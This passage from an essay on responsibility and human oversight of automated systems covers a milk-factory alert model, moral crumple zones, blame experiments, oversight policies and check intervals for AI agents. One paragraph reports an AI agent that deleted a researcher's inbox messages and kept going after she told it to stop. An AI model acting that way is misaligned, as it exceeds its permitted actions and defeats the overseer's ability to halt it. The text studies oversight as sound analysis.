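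Each tank gives 4.8 true alerts a day, so an alert is true 99.975% of the time. Operators estimate that they can tell from memory whether a tank is full about 90% of the time. Even when an operator believes the tank is full, there is still only a 0.225% chance that the alert is false. The operator can press the button, or spend 15 minutes climbing the tank to look. Flushing a full tank costs 5,040 shekels on average, and checking an empty one costs 750. The expected costs for an operator who doubts the alert are:

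Flush: 0.00225 × 5,040 ≈ 11 shekels

Check: 0.99775 × 750 ≈ 748 shekels

Checking would be worthwhile only if the chance of a false alert were above about 13%. An operator's doubt would raise it that far only if their memory were right about 99.8% of the time. The rational operator therefore flushes the tank after every alert. The alert then fully determines the action, so H(X|Y) and the operator's measured responsibility are both zero.

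The researchers then described a case to five people at the factory. On a busy morning, an operator trusted a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The shift supervisor had filled that tank half an hour earlier but was out of the room. A control-room operator thought the operator in the story had little responsibility. A shift supervisor held the operator fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave similar answers. The researchers asked only one person from each job, so this is mainly an illustration. But in earlier laboratory work, they also found that people assign more responsibility to someone else than to themselves in the same situation.

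The critics thought the operator should have called the supervisor, an option the calculation leaves out. A call that settles the matter is worth up to 11 shekels if the operator already has doubts, so a quick one would make sense, but it is worth only about 0.14 shekels if the operator has none. The critics knew how the story ended, but nothing in it suggests that the operator had reason to doubt this alert, one of around 144 the factory gets each day.

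The measure also does not cover the managers, who knew that a sensor failed about once a month. If every failure ruins a tank of milk, the factory loses about 60,000 shekels a year, and someone could compare that loss with the price of a second sensor on each tank. So even when the operator scores zero, someone else may be responsible for leaving the fault in place.

Douer and Meyer acknowledge other limits of their model. It assumes stable conditions and full knowledge of the person and the machine, and it ignores time. It averages over many occasions, so it can't show who caused a particular accident. It measures only causal contribution, so an operator who scores zero may still have a duty to report a sensor that keeps failing.

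### Whom people blame

The milk operator resembles the operators Elish (2019) describes in *Moral Crumple Zones*. Elish argues that an operator who takes the blame protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside.

One of Elish's two main cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, which made the accident much worse. Their mistake was a wrongful stop, though people usually remember the accident as a failure to intervene. The other is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its speed sensors iced over and the autopilot handed control to a startled crew.

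Two case studies can't show how common this pattern is. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested part of it experimentally in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*. Participants read about a car that had killed a pedestrian. The car had a primary driver and a secondary driver who could take over, and either could be a person or a machine.

In some stories, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver took over and hit the pedestrian. Only the secondary driver had made a mistake, and participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. In other stories, the primary driver was heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to take over. Both drivers had made mistakes, and participants blamed the machine less than the person.

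This supports Elish's worry when a machine errs and a person fails to correct it. The safety driver in Tempe was in that situation. But in the first kind of story, where the machine alone was at fault, participants blamed the machine, which is evidence against a general habit of blaming the human.

There is very little research on whether people blame a harmful stop more or less than a harmful failure to stop. The experiments on cars come close, but the wrongful takeover in them was a swerve rather than a stop. They also can't show which kind of mistake people blame more, because one kind of story contains a single error and the other contains two.

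Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) found that people often judge a harmful act more severely than an equally harmful failure to act. This is general research on blame, so applying it here is only a guess, but who gets blamed could depend on the default. Stopping a running pump is an act, so people might judge a wrong stop harshly. Under default-block, the act is letting something run, so people might hardly notice the harm from a refusal.

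People may judge machines by a different standard. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) asked people about a runaway train that would kill several people unless someone diverted it towards one. Participants blamed a robot more than a human for leaving the train on its course. A direct test would describe the same injury as the result of either an unnecessary stop or a missed one, and vary whether a person or a machine made the decision.

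### What has to come with the name

Whether blame is fair doesn't depend on whether it changes what people do. It would be unfair to dismiss the milk operator for trusting an alert that is right 99.975% of the time, even if the threat of dismissal made the operator slightly more careful. It can also be fair to hold a manager accountable for a bad decision when knowing they would be held accountable didn't improve the decision.

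*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that call for human oversight of software used by governments. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some stress that officials may depart from the software's advice, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green concludes from earlier experiments that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies make flawed software look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff.

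He would make the agency justify using the software at all, and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public can review the plan. That puts responsibility on people who can still change the design. It could also keep useful software out of service while the agency gathers evidence. Skitka's students made more mistakes without their automated aid, and the people harmed by slower or worse human decisions during the delay would be hard to identify.

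Defenders of responsibility anchoring can accept most of this and reply that naming someone fails on its own, because the person also needs authority, information, time and a control that works. The 2000 experiment fits that reply fairly well. If its students had the same setup as those in Skitka's report, they had gauges that were always right, several seconds to respond and buttons that worked. Accountability helped them use what they had. The milk operator had no comparable gauge and had to call the supervisor or leave the control room to get better information.

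Yan's results are harder for the defenders to explain. Participants with standing rules saw a description of each action sent to them and could refuse it, but they still approved more than half of the overreach. Those who decided on every action individually still approved about 40% of it. Perhaps participants needed somebody to answer to, or something real to lose. No experiment seems to have named people as responsible, given them authority, information, time and a working control, and then removed one of these conditions at a time to see which matters most.

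Douer and Meyer use "responsibility-authority double bind" for a job that makes someone answer for an outcome without the right to control it. A missing control can be less obvious than missing authority. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, then watched it delete messages from her inbox and carry on after she told it to stop. She had the right to stop the agent, but her instruction wasn't connected to anything that could make it stop.

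*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the work goes ahead, from an effective gate, where a rejection changes what can happen next. A company can find out which it has by rejecting something harmless and checking whether it still runs. Jarmak advises assigning responsibility only where control exists.

Philosophers have a stricter test, called meaningful human control, which came out of the debate on autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018) gave it two conditions, which Calvert (2025) applies to other machines in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and intentions. The tracing condition requires at least one person who can control the system and bears moral responsibility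 for what it does.

A named person may satisfy neither tracing nor tracking. A chief executive who signs a certificate without understanding what the trading software can do probably fails tracing. Liu's ruleset fails tracking when its veto holds even though the plant manager knows that the battery's temperature sensor has drifted. A car that brakes hard for a plastic bag also fails tracking, so the condition is useful for judging wrong stops as well as wrong continuations.

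But the two conditions are hard to apply. The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons should prevail when the plant manager wants power and the safety engineer wants the battery off. Calvert also argues that control is spread among designers, regulators and users, which is realistic but brings back the problem of many hands.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, turn to practical questions about AI agents: what a reviewer needs to know, and how often someone should check. They use "anchor" for a point where outside information or human judgment enters a system, not for the person who answers for it. They still hold that whoever signs off needs the evidence, time and power to act. If an agent gets each step right with probability at least p, given that the earlier steps were right, the chance that L steps in a row are right is at least pᴸ. To keep that guarantee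 at or above a target τ, the longest gap between checks is

L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋

where ln is the natural logarithm and the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, someone or something should check every 13 steps.

A task of 100 steps then needs eight checks. If each check corrects at least 99% of the errors that reach it, the chance that at least one of the eight leaves an error in place is at most 3.8%. The 99% is illustrative and would be high for a tired person clicking "approve". At 90%, the limit rises to about 33%. Skitka's students, who had reliable gauges, resisted only about a third of the wrong instructions they received.
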